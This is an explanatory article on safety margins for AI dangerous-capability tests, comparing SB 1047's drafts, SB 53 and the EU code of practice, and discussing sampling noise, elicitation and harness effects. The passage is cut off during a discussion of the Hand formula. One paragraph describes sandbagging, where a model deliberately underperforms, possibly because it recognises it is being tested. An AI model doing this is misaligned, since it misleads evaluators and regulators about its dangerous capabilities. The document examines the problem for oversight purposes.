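# Safety margins for AI capability tests in SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU code of practice

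## Why a capability test needs a safety margin

A capability test is a set of tasks that an AI developer or outside evaluator gives a model to find out what it can do. Some tests measure abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as growing a dangerous pathogen or breaking into a power grid's control systems. These tests use substitute tasks because the real ones would be too dangerous. Before testing, the developer sets a threshold, the score above which it will treat the model as dangerous. Comparing the model's score with this threshold can determine whether the model goes on sale and with what safeguards.

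A test can miss abilities that a model has, and the model may become more capable later. A safety margin is a gap between the score and the threshold that allows for both. Three legal texts treat this margin differently: SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024; SB 53, the narrower California law that followed it; and the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The phrase "reasonable margin for safety" comes from SB 1047, but only from versions that were later amended. It was part of the definition of an exemption, which the proposed amendments eliminated, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis, *SB 1047*. The developer duties in the version that the legislature passed do not contain the phrase.

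### How a score becomes a verdict

Take an invented example. A developer writes 50 tasks on biological weapons and sets the threshold at 40% of tasks solved. The model solves 10 of them, a score of 20%. With no margin, the developer compares 20 with 40 and treats the model as below the line. With a margin of 15 points, the developer adds 15 to the score first. The total of 35 is still below 40, so the verdict stands, but a model that scored 30% would now fail. For a score S, a threshold T and a margin m, the developer treats the model as safely below only when S + m < T. (A margin need not be a number. A developer can also put its threshold at an easier task than the one it really fears, and the distance between the two tasks does the same work.)

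Solving a task under fair conditions in a capability test shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may just have had a poor prompt, a missing tool or too little time. The test score is therefore closer to a lower bound on what the model can do than to a measurement of it.

A test score can also overstate a model's capability. The model may have seen the answers in its training data, or the written questions may be much easier than the laboratory work they represent. Fixing those errors requires better test tasks. A safety margin guards against scores that are too low, which could lead a developer to clear a dangerous model.

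### Four sources of error

The most familiar source of error in a test score is sampling noise. A test with 50 tasks covers only a small sample of what a weapon-builder might need to ask, and a model often answers the same question differently on different runs. If the tasks are independent draws, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1−p)/n). A score of 20% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 5.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%. With 200 tasks, the interval narrows to roughly 14% to 26%. Noise raises scores as often as it lowers them, and a developer can estimate it from its own data and reduce it by adding more tasks and more runs.

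Elicitation is the technical work of bringing out abilities that a model has or could readily acquire, and under-elicitation is a test's failure to do so. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual methods: more computation while the model works on an answer, looser rate limits, tools, prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on new data) and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps). It also calls for evaluators to have the budget to look for software bugs and refusals, both of which can artificially lower a score. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score close to zero on them even though it could answer most of them.

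The number of attempts alone can change a model's score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' practice with the code, notes pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under pass@5, the model gets five tries at a task and passes if any one succeeds. If a model has a one-in-five chance on every task and its tries are independent, it will score about 20% with one try and about 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) with five. The real gain is usually smaller because a model tends to fail the same hard tasks repeatedly. But an attacker who can recognise a right answer can also try more than once, and a single-try score doesn't account for that.

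Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance in a test. Unlike under-elicitation, it can happen even when the evaluator has done everything well. If the model fails consistently, running more tasks only narrows the interval around a wrong score. Better prompts and tools may not help either, particularly if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Sandbagging is also the hardest of these errors to cover with a margin, because the score gives no upper limit on how much ability the model has held back.

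A model can also become more capable after it is tested. A post-training modification is a change to a model's capabilities after its initial training, such as fine-tuning, added tools or removed safeguards. An accurate test result may be too low six months later if someone has since connected the model to better software or trained it further on specialist data. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March 2024 version of the bill counted a capability as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model.

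The distinction between under-elicitation and later gains depends partly on when a technique becomes available. Leaving out a technique that is available at the time of the test is under-elicitation. But an evaluator can't use a technique that is invented a year later, and can at best forecast that something like it will come, so even a developer with an excellent testing team needs a margin.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

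A recent result shows how much a test's set-up can change a score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

The two scores came from different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game state, passes on its move and controls what it can remember between moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a conversation that has grown too long.

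OpenAI had described the effect of these features two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Without retraining the model, OpenAI retained the reasoning and switched on compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces). OpenAI sells the interface its post recommends, so it had a reason to like this finding, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also support it.

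The headline pair mixes two changes, because ARC Prize obtained the 62.7% at the "max" setting of reasoning effort and the 99.9% at "high". A comparison at equal effort is cleaner:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness accounts for 36 points at "max" effort and about 80 at "low". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlighted the last row, where Astra in the adapter, with no reasoning effort, beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The Standard run at "max" scored lower than the adapter run even though it cost more ($26,098 against $17,332). An evaluator with only the Standard harness could have used the highest effort setting and still underestimated Astra's score by more than a third of the scale.

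Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its own provider built for it. The adapter's conditions are more relevant to a danger threshold, since a malicious customer can use those features too. If the threshold were 80%, Astra's Standard score would have stayed below it even with a 15-point margin, but its adapter score at the same effort would have been 19 points above the threshold.

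That threshold is imaginary because ARC-AGI-3 does not measure dangerous capability. Its games have fixed rules and closed goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. A high score is no evidence that a model can help with a pathogen or a computer intrusion. The 36-point gap does not carry over to other tests either, because memory between moves matters a great deal in a game with hundreds of turns and hardly at all in a single exam question. A long hacking exercise is probably closer to the game. The example does show that a reputable evaluator can test a capable model and get a score far below what the same model reaches in another ordinary set-up.

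### What a law can demand

One way for a lawmaker to address these errors is to require a margin, so that the developer must treat a model as dangerous before its score reaches the threshold. A margin is the only requirement that directly changes how the developer interprets a given result, and it can cover gains that no test could have found. The right size is hard to determine, though. Statistical methods can estimate sampling noise, but there is no comparable formula for sandbagging or future software improvements, and a law that doesn't specify the size leaves much of the decision to the developer.

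An elicitation standard is a legal requirement for how hard the evaluator must try to draw out the model's abilities during the test. It might require, for instance, at least the skill and tools that a likely attacker would have. A good standard raises the score towards the model's real ability, so a smaller margin is enough, but it cannot reveal abilities that nobody yet knows how to elicit.

A general duty of care doesn't prescribe a test or a margin. It requires the developer to act as a reasonable developer would, and a court may later have to decide whether the developer did. Reasonable care could include careful testing and a sensible margin, and what the duty requires can change as testing improves. However, a developer cannot be sure beforehand how much care is enough.

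The lightest requirement is that a developer disclose how it tests, where it sets its thresholds and what it does when a model crosses one. Disclosure sets no minimum quality for the method, but it lets outsiders judge a result. The Next Web found that after Astra's launch, many accounts compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. Readers who knew the method could have seen that the comparison was unfair.

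The three texts combine these demands differently. For SB 1047 the table describes the bill as the legislature passed it.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Passed and vetoed in 2024 | Signed 29 September 2025 | Published 10 July 2025 |
| Legal status | Never became law | In force since 1 January 2026 | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act |
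| Who is bound | Nobody; it was to cover developers of models above set levels of training compute and cost | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| Margin | No (superseded versions only) | No | Yes, of no fixed size |
| Standard of elicitation | No | No | Yes, at least state of the art |
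| General duty of care | Yes, reasonable care | No | No; specific commitments instead |
| Disclosure of own method | Yes, a written safety protocol | Yes, a published framework | Yes, to the AI Office |

*Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a late version of the bill that required the developer's protocol to include tests carried out with reasonable care and to explain how it dealt with post-training modifications. SB 1047 would therefore have treated elicitation as part of reasonable care, without setting a separate standard for it. SB 53 is narrower, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists requirements to disclose testing among the provisions that lawmakers removed from the bill.

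In the EU column, "voluntary" means that providers can choose whether to sign the code. The AI Act's obligations bind them either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* presents the code as one adequate way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send their reports to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers.

SB 53 does not require a safety margin, but under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. A developer that includes a margin in its framework therefore has a legal duty to keep to it, while a competitor that leaves one out does not.

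## SB 1047 in spring 2024: the "reasonable margin for safety"

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The introduced text, State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to "covered models", which it defined as models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train in 2024, or that would perform about as well. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", a formal finding that the model was well short of being dangerous. The safety margin was part of the test for this finding, and a developer that made the finding was exempt from most of the bill's duties.

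Under that test, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety" and the possibility of post-training modifications. The clause did not quantify the margin.

The legislature had amended the bill six times by 5 June, and two of those amendments changed the clause. The 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The new name is more accurate because it describes the developer's relief from most duties and no longer suggests that anyone had certified the model as safe. The 5 June version changed the standard of proof.

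| Version | Name | Must the developer consider it before training? | Standard of proof | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Positive safety determination | Yes ("shall determine") | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | "reasonable margin for safety" |
| 16 April | Limited duty exemption | No ("may determine") | "reasonably exclude the possibility" | Same words |
| 5 June | Limited duty exemption | No | "provide reasonable assurance" | Same words |

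Later amendments removed the exemption altogether, and the margin went with it.

The June change was probably smaller than it looks. "Reasonably" had already softened "exclude", and the introduced bill already used "reasonable assurance" as the standard for a developer's written safety protocol. But the June text also stated that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, which would have helped a developer with ordinary test data. The invented model from the previous section solved 20% of 50 tasks, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 31%. Under the old wording, a critic could argue that the developer had not excluded the small chance of a true rate above 31%, an argument that is weaker under the June wording.

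### What counted as hazardous

A hazardous capability was the ability of a covered model to enable certain harms in a way that would be "significantly more difficult" without a covered model. The introduced text listed four kinds of harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones;
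- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The June text narrowed the third item to conduct that injured someone or involved stealing or harming property. It also required the "other threats" to be grave.

None of these is a test score. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its April hearing, the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, wanted the $500 million damage figure removed because it thought damage on that scale would be extremely hard to assess in preliminary testing. A developer would have had to decide what score on a set of hacking exercises corresponded to an attack of that size before it could leave a margin below that score. An error in that decision could easily have been larger than the margin.

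The definition included capabilities that would emerge only after outside experts modified the model. The relevant score was therefore the one those experts could get after their modifications, and a low score from the developer's own quick test of the finished product proved little. Refusals gave no protection either, because experts could train them away.

The definition also needed a baseline for judging whether a harm would be "more difficult" to cause without a model. The February text used a world with no covered models at all, so a new model could count as hazardous even if several competitors already sold equivalents. The California Legislature's June text excluded only covered models that did not qualify for the exemption. An attacker in that world could still use every exempt model, so a new model's help would count only if it went beyond what those models offered.

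On a literal reading, this fixed one problem and created two others. The definitions became circular, because whether a model was exempt depended on whether it had a hazardous capability, which depended on which models were exempt. The baseline could also drift. If each new model makes an attack slightly easier than the last exempt model did, and no single step is significant, each can qualify as exempt. After ten steps, the exempt models may offer help that no developer could have justified in a single step. A margin makes each step smaller but doesn't stop the drift.

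### One buffer or two

It is unclear whether "come close" and "reasonable margin" were two separate buffers or two descriptions of the same one. As in the previous section, S is the score, T the threshold and m the margin; let g be the gain the developer expects from later modifications. If "close" means "within the margin", a model qualifies when S + m + g < T. If closeness is a further buffer c, the model qualifies only when S + m + g + c < T.

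The choice of reading could decide whether a model qualifies. If the threshold is 40%, the model scores 20%, the margin is 15 points and the expected gain is 3 points, the total is 38%. The model qualifies on the one-buffer reading but probably fails on the two-buffer reading, because 38% is close to 40% in the ordinary sense of "close".

The clause more likely called for one buffer than two, though a cautious developer would have left room for two. The argument for two is that courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute its own effect, and the clause's literal test is whether a model may come close *after* the developer has accounted for the margin. But the rest of the bill fits one buffer better. A developer without an exemption had to write a testing protocol that separately described how the tests dealt with expert fine-tuning, possible post-training modifications and the margin.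 None of these items concerns closeness. Under the June text, the regulator also had to consider which models lacked hazardous capabilities "when accounting for a reasonable margin for safety", again with no mention of closeness.

In the same list, post-training modifications had their own allowance, in addition to the margin. Together, the parts of the clause cover the four sources of error fairly well. Expert fine-tuning addresses under-elicitation, the allowance for modifications addresses later gains, and the margin has to cover sampling noise and sandbagging.

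### Claiming the exemption

A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. Because there is no model to test before training, the bill let the developer use a comparison with another model. In the February text, the developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would score lower than a reference model on all the relevant benchmarks. The reference could be a model too small for the bill to cover, provided it "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", or another model that already had a positive safety determination.

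The 8 April text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) also required the new model to have no greater general capability than the reference model. The June text dropped the benchmarks and required only equal or lesser general capability, so an exact tie was now enough. It probably dropped the benchmarks because it also removed them from the definition of a covered model, where they had come from.

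The comparison route would have spared most developers a great deal of work. Only the company with the strongest model would have had to show from scratch that a new level of capability was safe, and developers of weaker models could have relied on that finding. The EU code also includes a comparison with safer models, under its own conditions.

However, general capability is an imperfect guide to danger. A model trained heavily on virology papers might be weaker overall than an exempt model and still give better advice on pathogens. Also, if the first developer left too small a margin, every later developer that relied on the comparison would repeat the mistake without running a test that might reveal it.

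After training, a developer that did not yet have the exemption had to test whether the model qualified. It had to follow its own written protocol, which specified the tests and the passing results. Because the protocol had to exist before training began, the developer would have committed itself to a margin before it knew the results. It could revise the protocol later, but it had to send the new version to the regulator within 10 business days, which would have left a record if it reduced the margin after a disappointing result.

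The bill would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, within California's Department of Technology. A developer that claimed the exemption before training would have had to send the division a certificate, under penalty of perjury, giving the basis for the claim. A certificate sent after training also had to include the test methods and results, and from 16 April the bill put this certificate under penalty of perjury too. Perjury requires deliberate falsehood, so an honest but badly chosen margin would not have been a crime.

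The bill did not require the division to approve anything. For a claim made after training, the developer could submit the certificate up to 30 days after the model's commercial release, so the public might have had access to the model before the division saw the test results.

### When the determination was wrong

The March amendments added a rule for good-faith errors, which the introduced bill did not have. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the amended bill, a developer that made such an error counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the duties for models without a determination.

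In the April and June texts, this protection covered only claims made before training. A new prompting technique discovered a year after release would have come long after the 30-day deadline, even though a safety margin is meant to allow for such discoveries. For claims based on tests of the finished model, the developer had to rely on a different rule, based on whether its determination had been unreasonable.

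A determination was unreasonable if it proved inaccurate because the developer had ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. The bill counted a weakness as reasonably foreseeable if, by the time of release, any of these had identified it: another developer of a comparable model, the Frontier Model Division, a federal standards body, or an independent organisation that the Division or the standards body cited. The standards body was the US AI Safety Institute in the February text and the National Institute of Standards and Technology from April.

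This rule made "reasonable" more specific than the margin clause did. In the ARC-AGI-3 episode from the previous section, a harness lowered a model's score by discarding its reasoning. If one company had found that problem in a test of dangerous capabilities, a competitor that later relied on the same harness to release a comparable model could not have called its determination reasonable. The text didn't require the first company to publish its finding, so in theory a developer could have been at fault for missing a weakness that only a rival knew about.

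An invention that came after release did not make the determination unreasonable under this rule, because nobody could have identified it in time. The developer still had to have allowed for post-training modifications in general.

### What a developer had to do without the exemption

Failing the test did not stop a developer from training its model. In the February text it first had to take several precautions:

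- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers;
- build the capability to shut down the model, with every copy in its control;
- follow the applicable guidance and industry best practice;
- write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of it, review it every year and give the regulator a copy.

The testing part of the protocol had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to explain how the tests incorporated the "requirement for reasonable margin for safety". Developers that never obtained the exemption therefore also had to write down what margin they would use, even if their model then failed to clear it.

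If the model still did not qualify after testing, the developer could release it commercially with reasonable safeguards against critical harm, the bill's term for the harms on the list above. The safeguards had to address misuse of both the model and versions that other people built from it. The developer also had to make harmful actions traceable to the model and its user, as far as was reasonable. Each year a senior executive had to certify compliance and describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might have.

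The bill barred the developer from beginning training only if these measures still left an "unreasonable risk" that a person, or the model itself, might be able to use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A similar ban applied to commercial release, but its text mentioned only the risk from people.

The margin therefore had a fairly modest legal effect, which was to decide whether a developer had to take on these duties. A developer with a model near the line could leave a generous margin, accept the duties and carry on, but one that wanted to avoid the expense had a reason to choose a smaller margin. The February text allowed a civil penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for a later one. In June the legislature based the percentages on the cost of the computing power instead, and limited covered models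 to those with more than $100 million of training compute. For a model just above that limit, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million.

### Guesswork before training

Industry groups objected to the idea of a finding before training. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that a developer has to train a model in order to test it, but that the bill prohibited training until the developer had made a positive determination, which the coalition called a "perpetual catch-22". The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which required a developer only to determine *whether* it could make the finding. A developer that could not make it could still train the model with the precautions in place. Two weeks after the hearing, the change from "shall" to "may" made that determination optional.

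The committee was right about the text, and the claim that the bill banned training is wrong. But the committee partly conceded a milder version of the objection, that any finding before training is guesswork, because it thought most developers would probably be unable to make a positive determination that early.

Wiener defended the computing threshold by explaining that a model's average performance rises predictably with the computing power used to train it, while its performance on any individual task is less predictable. Forecasts of general capability are therefore fairly dependable, and the comparison route required only those. It is much harder to predict whether a model will be able to help with a particular kind of attack. The early exemption was defensible for a model well behind the leaders, but much less so for one at the frontier, where the margin mattered most.

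### A margin with no number

Nothing specified how large a reasonable margin had to be. The Senate Judiciary Committee noted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law, but worried that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions and standards that they might be hard to interpret. The committee did not single out the margin. It wanted concrete benchmarks, so that developers would know what to do and prosecutors could hold them to it. The industry coalition suggested waiting until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work on standards.

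According to the committee, Wiener replied that the guidance had to be open-ended because the field was still changing and no one could yet specify everything in detail. He promised to keep working on the balance. His reply is a fair answer to a demand for a single figure, because a margin of 15 points means something different on a test with 50 multiple-choice questions than on a week-long hacking exercise, and a fixed number would soon have been wrong for both.

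The bill left the method to the developer and to later guidance, rather than setting, for example, a confidence level for sampling noise or a minimum amount of expert effort. In the June text, the Frontier Model Division had until 1 July 2026 to issue technical thresholds for the exemption, but only for the comparison route. In preparing them, it had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified, after allowing a reasonable margin, as having or lacking hazardous capabilities. The guidance would thus have started from margins that developers or evaluators had already chosen. Two companies with the same score might reasonably have reached opposite conclusions.

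### Unlimited retraining

The most technical objection was to the bill's definition of post-training modifications, which covered changes made "by any means" and set no limit on additional training. The bill also treated any modified copy of a model as a "derivative model", however extensive the changes.

Critics pointed out in spring 2024 that any model could count as hazardous under these definitions. For example, someone could take a copy of a covered model that knows no chemistry, train it on chemical weapons research with ten times the original computing power, and end up with a dangerous system. Legally, this system would be a modified version of the harmless model, and the original developer had to account for the possibility of such post-training modifications. If the definitions were read literally, no developer of a covered model could have excluded that possibility, so none could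 have obtained the exemption.

The requirement that harm be significantly harder without a covered model did not solve this problem. The person in the example gained very little from the original model, since almost all the work went into the retraining. But the baseline in the February text was a world with no covered models at all, where the attack would be harder, so the definition could be met regardless of how much the original model had contributed.

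The same definitions could also let a company avoid the bill's main duties, which fell on the developers of non-derivative models. A company could take an existing model, do ten times as much training on top of it and argue that the result was a derivative for which the original developer was still responsible.

A sensible judge would probably have avoided this absurd result by relying on the word "reasonably" to disregard a modification that amounted to building a new model. But developers had to certify their conclusions under penalty of perjury, which made it uncomfortable to depend on that reading.

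In response, the drafters added a threshold to the California Legislature's June text. A model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original would count as a new model rather than a derivative. A developer that let others fine-tune its model would also have to give them enough information to work out whether they had exceeded the threshold.

This dealt with extreme cases such as the chemistry example, but the original developer still had a lot to foresee. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, 25% is 2.5 × 10²⁵. Wiener had told the Judiciary Committee that the largest models to date were believed to have used only about 10²⁵. So the developer would have had to judge whether retraining on two and a half times the scale of the largest known training run could make a harmless model dangerous.

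The 25% limit also appeared in only one of the two definitions, that of "derivative model". "Post-training modification" still meant a change by any means, and the exemption depended on this second definition. A developer could have argued that the limit implicitly applied to both, which would have been the sensible reading. Even then, it covered only the computing power used for fine-tuning. Developers could still add new tools or combine the model with other software without limit, and these changes can make a model much more capable with hardly any additional training.

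## SB 1047 as passed: reasonable care instead of a margin

The 5 June text was the last to contain the margin, and it lasted 15 days. On 18 June the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection voted to abolish the limited duty exemption. According to the bill history on LegiPlex, the Assembly amended the text on 20 June. In August, a second important change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" as the standard for developers. The Assembly's Appropriations Committee approved that amendment on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the bill on 19 and 22 August.

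The California State Assembly's committee analysis gave two reasons for abolishing the exemption. The committee thought it was confusing to ask developers to assess a model before it existed, and that it made little sense to exempt some models when the bill treated all models above a computing threshold as inherently risky. Neither reason concerned the margin. The bill had mentioned the margin in the definition of the exemption and in two rules for the testing protocol. The committee struck out all three passages without discussing whether the bill still needed an allowance for test error.

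The same amendments required a developer to determine whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm, rather than whether it had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. Risk depends on what a model can do, but also on its safeguards, who has access to it and what an attacker could do without it. A margin below an unreasonable risk is therefore much harder to define than a margin below a capability threshold.

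| Text | What the developer had to judge | Standard | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Whether the model had, or might come close to, a hazardous capability | Reasonable assurance | Yes |
| 20 June | Whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable assurance | No |
| As passed | Whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Reasonable care | No |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained the August change by saying that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm. He worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, and presented the new wording mostly as a clarification. thezvi, who also supported the bill, called it "a more relaxed standard", which seems more accurate. A developer that tested a model as well as anyone could and still got ambiguous results would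 struggle to claim reasonable assurance, but it could claim to have tested with reasonable care, because care depends on the developer's conduct rather than the strength of the evidence.

A less noticed August amendment also affected margins by removing the requirement that the protocol name specific tests and passing results before training. According to Calvin's overview, the reason was that testing is iterative and a developer may not be able to specify every test in advance. That is a fair point, but the final bill required only a "testing procedure" before training, so a developer could have chosen a passing score after seeing its model's results.

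The final text sent to the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer contains the terms "margin," "limited duty exemption" or "reasonable assurance."

### Changes after training

The bill kept its broad definition of post-training modification, and section 22602(n) still covered changes made "by any means".

Three parts of section 22603(a)(3) required the developer's protocol to deal with such changes before training began:

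- Under (C), the testing procedure had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or any "covered model derivative", posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- Under (D), the protocol had to describe in detail how the procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications.
- Under (E), it had to describe how the procedure dealt with the possibility that someone would use the model to modify a model or create another one, in a way that could lead to critical harm.

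The last of these is about using the model as a tool. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens might still write good training code, and someone could use that code to build a model that doesn't refuse.

(D) and (E) required a developer only to describe its method. Earlier versions of the bill had also required the tests to reflect what outside experts could get out of the model after fine-tuning it. That requirement, the closest SB 1047 came to an elicitation standard, is missing from the final text. A developer could have satisfied (D) and (E) by describing a fairly weak method in detail, and an objection to the method would have had to rely on the requirement of reasonable care in (C).

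Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies with added software or other changes, and copies that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning that exceeded that level and cost more than $10 million created a new covered model, and whoever had done the fine-tuning became responsible for it. The California State Assembly's committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range. It compared a leaked and possibly unreliable report that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Thirty per cent of 13 trillion is 3.9 trillion, so a developer would have had to anticipate retraining on up to about 20 million times as much data as it takes to produce a visible change.

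The August amendments eased this burden by limiting critical harm to harm that a developer's model had "caused or materially enabled". Calvin's overview discusses a case much like the chemistry example in the previous section and concludes that the original developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have started from scratch.

The definition of derivatives also seems to contain a drafting slip. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excludes fine-tuning that costs less than $10 million, the only kind most attackers could afford. The drafters can hardly have intended that, and thezvi's guide describes the bill as making the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tuning. The slip mattered less for testing than for liability, because the protocol had to address all post-training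 modifications, whatever they cost.

### From the test to the release

Section 22603(b) required a developer to assess whether the finished model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to do this before releasing the model or using it internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. For example, a company would have had to complete the assessment before using an unreleased model to write the company's own software.

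The developer had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to make the model's actions traceable.

"Reasonably capable" is a lower standard than proof that a model can do something, so a cautious developer could have applied it to a model that scored just below a threshold. In the invented example from the first section, where the threshold is 40% of tasks solved, a developer could have decided that a model scoring 35% was reasonably capable of causing the harm. The bill did not require that decision, and another developer could have used the same score to argue that the model was not reasonably capable.

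Safeguards also made test results harder to interpret. The testing procedure had to take them into account "as appropriate", so a model's refusals could count in its favour, which the early definition of hazardous capability did not allow. But the tests also had to consider post-training modifications, including the removal of safeguards. The sensible way to satisfy both rules would have been to test the model with and without its refusals and then assess how easily a user could remove them. If anyone can download a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the score without refusals is the one that matters. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could have given the refusals more credit.

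The bill also changed the baseline for harm. In the early versions, the test was whether a harm would be significantly more difficult to cause without a covered model. The final text excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to Calvin, the harm would still have counted if a model pulled together obscure but public virology papers to help release a bioweapon. Information from other covered models did not count as available elsewhere, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that a competitor's covered model gave it too. This mostly removed the drift described in the previous section, in which each new exempt model lowers the baseline for the next. The Assembly committee noticed a remaining gap, because information that someone finds online may have come from another advanced model.

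Section 22603(c) banned the use or release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The previous version had told developers to "refrain" from release, and the committee worried that this might require them only to try. The final text used "shall not". The June amendments had removed a ban on starting to train a model that posed an unreasonable risk, so the final prohibition applied only after training.

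The ban did not mention reasonable care, so it is unclear whether a developer would have broken the law by releasing a model that passed careful tests and later turned out to be dangerous. It would have if "unreasonable risk" meant the actual risk, but not if it meant the risk that a competent developer could have recognised at the time. The second reading is more plausible, because negligence law usually judges a risk by what was foreseeable, and because the August amendments were supposed to stop requiring developers to foresee everything. The first reading would have given developers a much stronger reason to leave a wide margin.

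After release, the developer had to review its protocol and reevaluate its safeguards every year. It also had to send the California Attorney General an annual statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of first use or release. Under section 22603(f), the statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm, even if the developer followed it.

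This part of the final bill came closest to the idea behind a safety margin. To answer honestly, a developer would have had to consider how its tests might have missed something, and to answer well, it would have had to go through the same errors that a margin covers. However, the bill required the developer to act on the answer only if the remaining risk was unreasonable, so a developer could have admitted in its statement that the tests might well have understated the model's abilities and still kept the model on sale.

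### Would reasonable care have required a margin?

Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, and developers owed it before anyone drafted SB 1047. Lawfare notes that a company already has this duty towards everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk of injury or property damage. The bill applied the duty to critical harms and listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met it. Section 22606(b) called them "relevant but not conclusive":

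1. the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
2. how faithfully the developer followed it;
3. whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models;
4. how rigorously the developer investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

None of these factors mentions a margin, but each could have supported an argument for one. A protocol that ignored test error would have looked poor under the first, and a developer that set a margin in writing and then ignored it would have done badly under the second. The third depends on what the rest of the industry does. A developer with no margin would have had to justify that if every leading competitor kept 15 points below its threshold, but the comparison would have helped it if none of them kept a margin either.

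The fourth factor is probably the most useful. The ALI Adviser argues that the prospect of tort liability can deter developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks, since an internal report about a danger may become evidence against the company. The fourth factor gave developers a reason to investigate anyway, because it made the rigour of the investigation part of the test for reasonable care.

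The Hand formula gives a more exact way to ask what care requires. It takes its name from Learned Hand, an American judge who set it out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents:

B < ΔP × L

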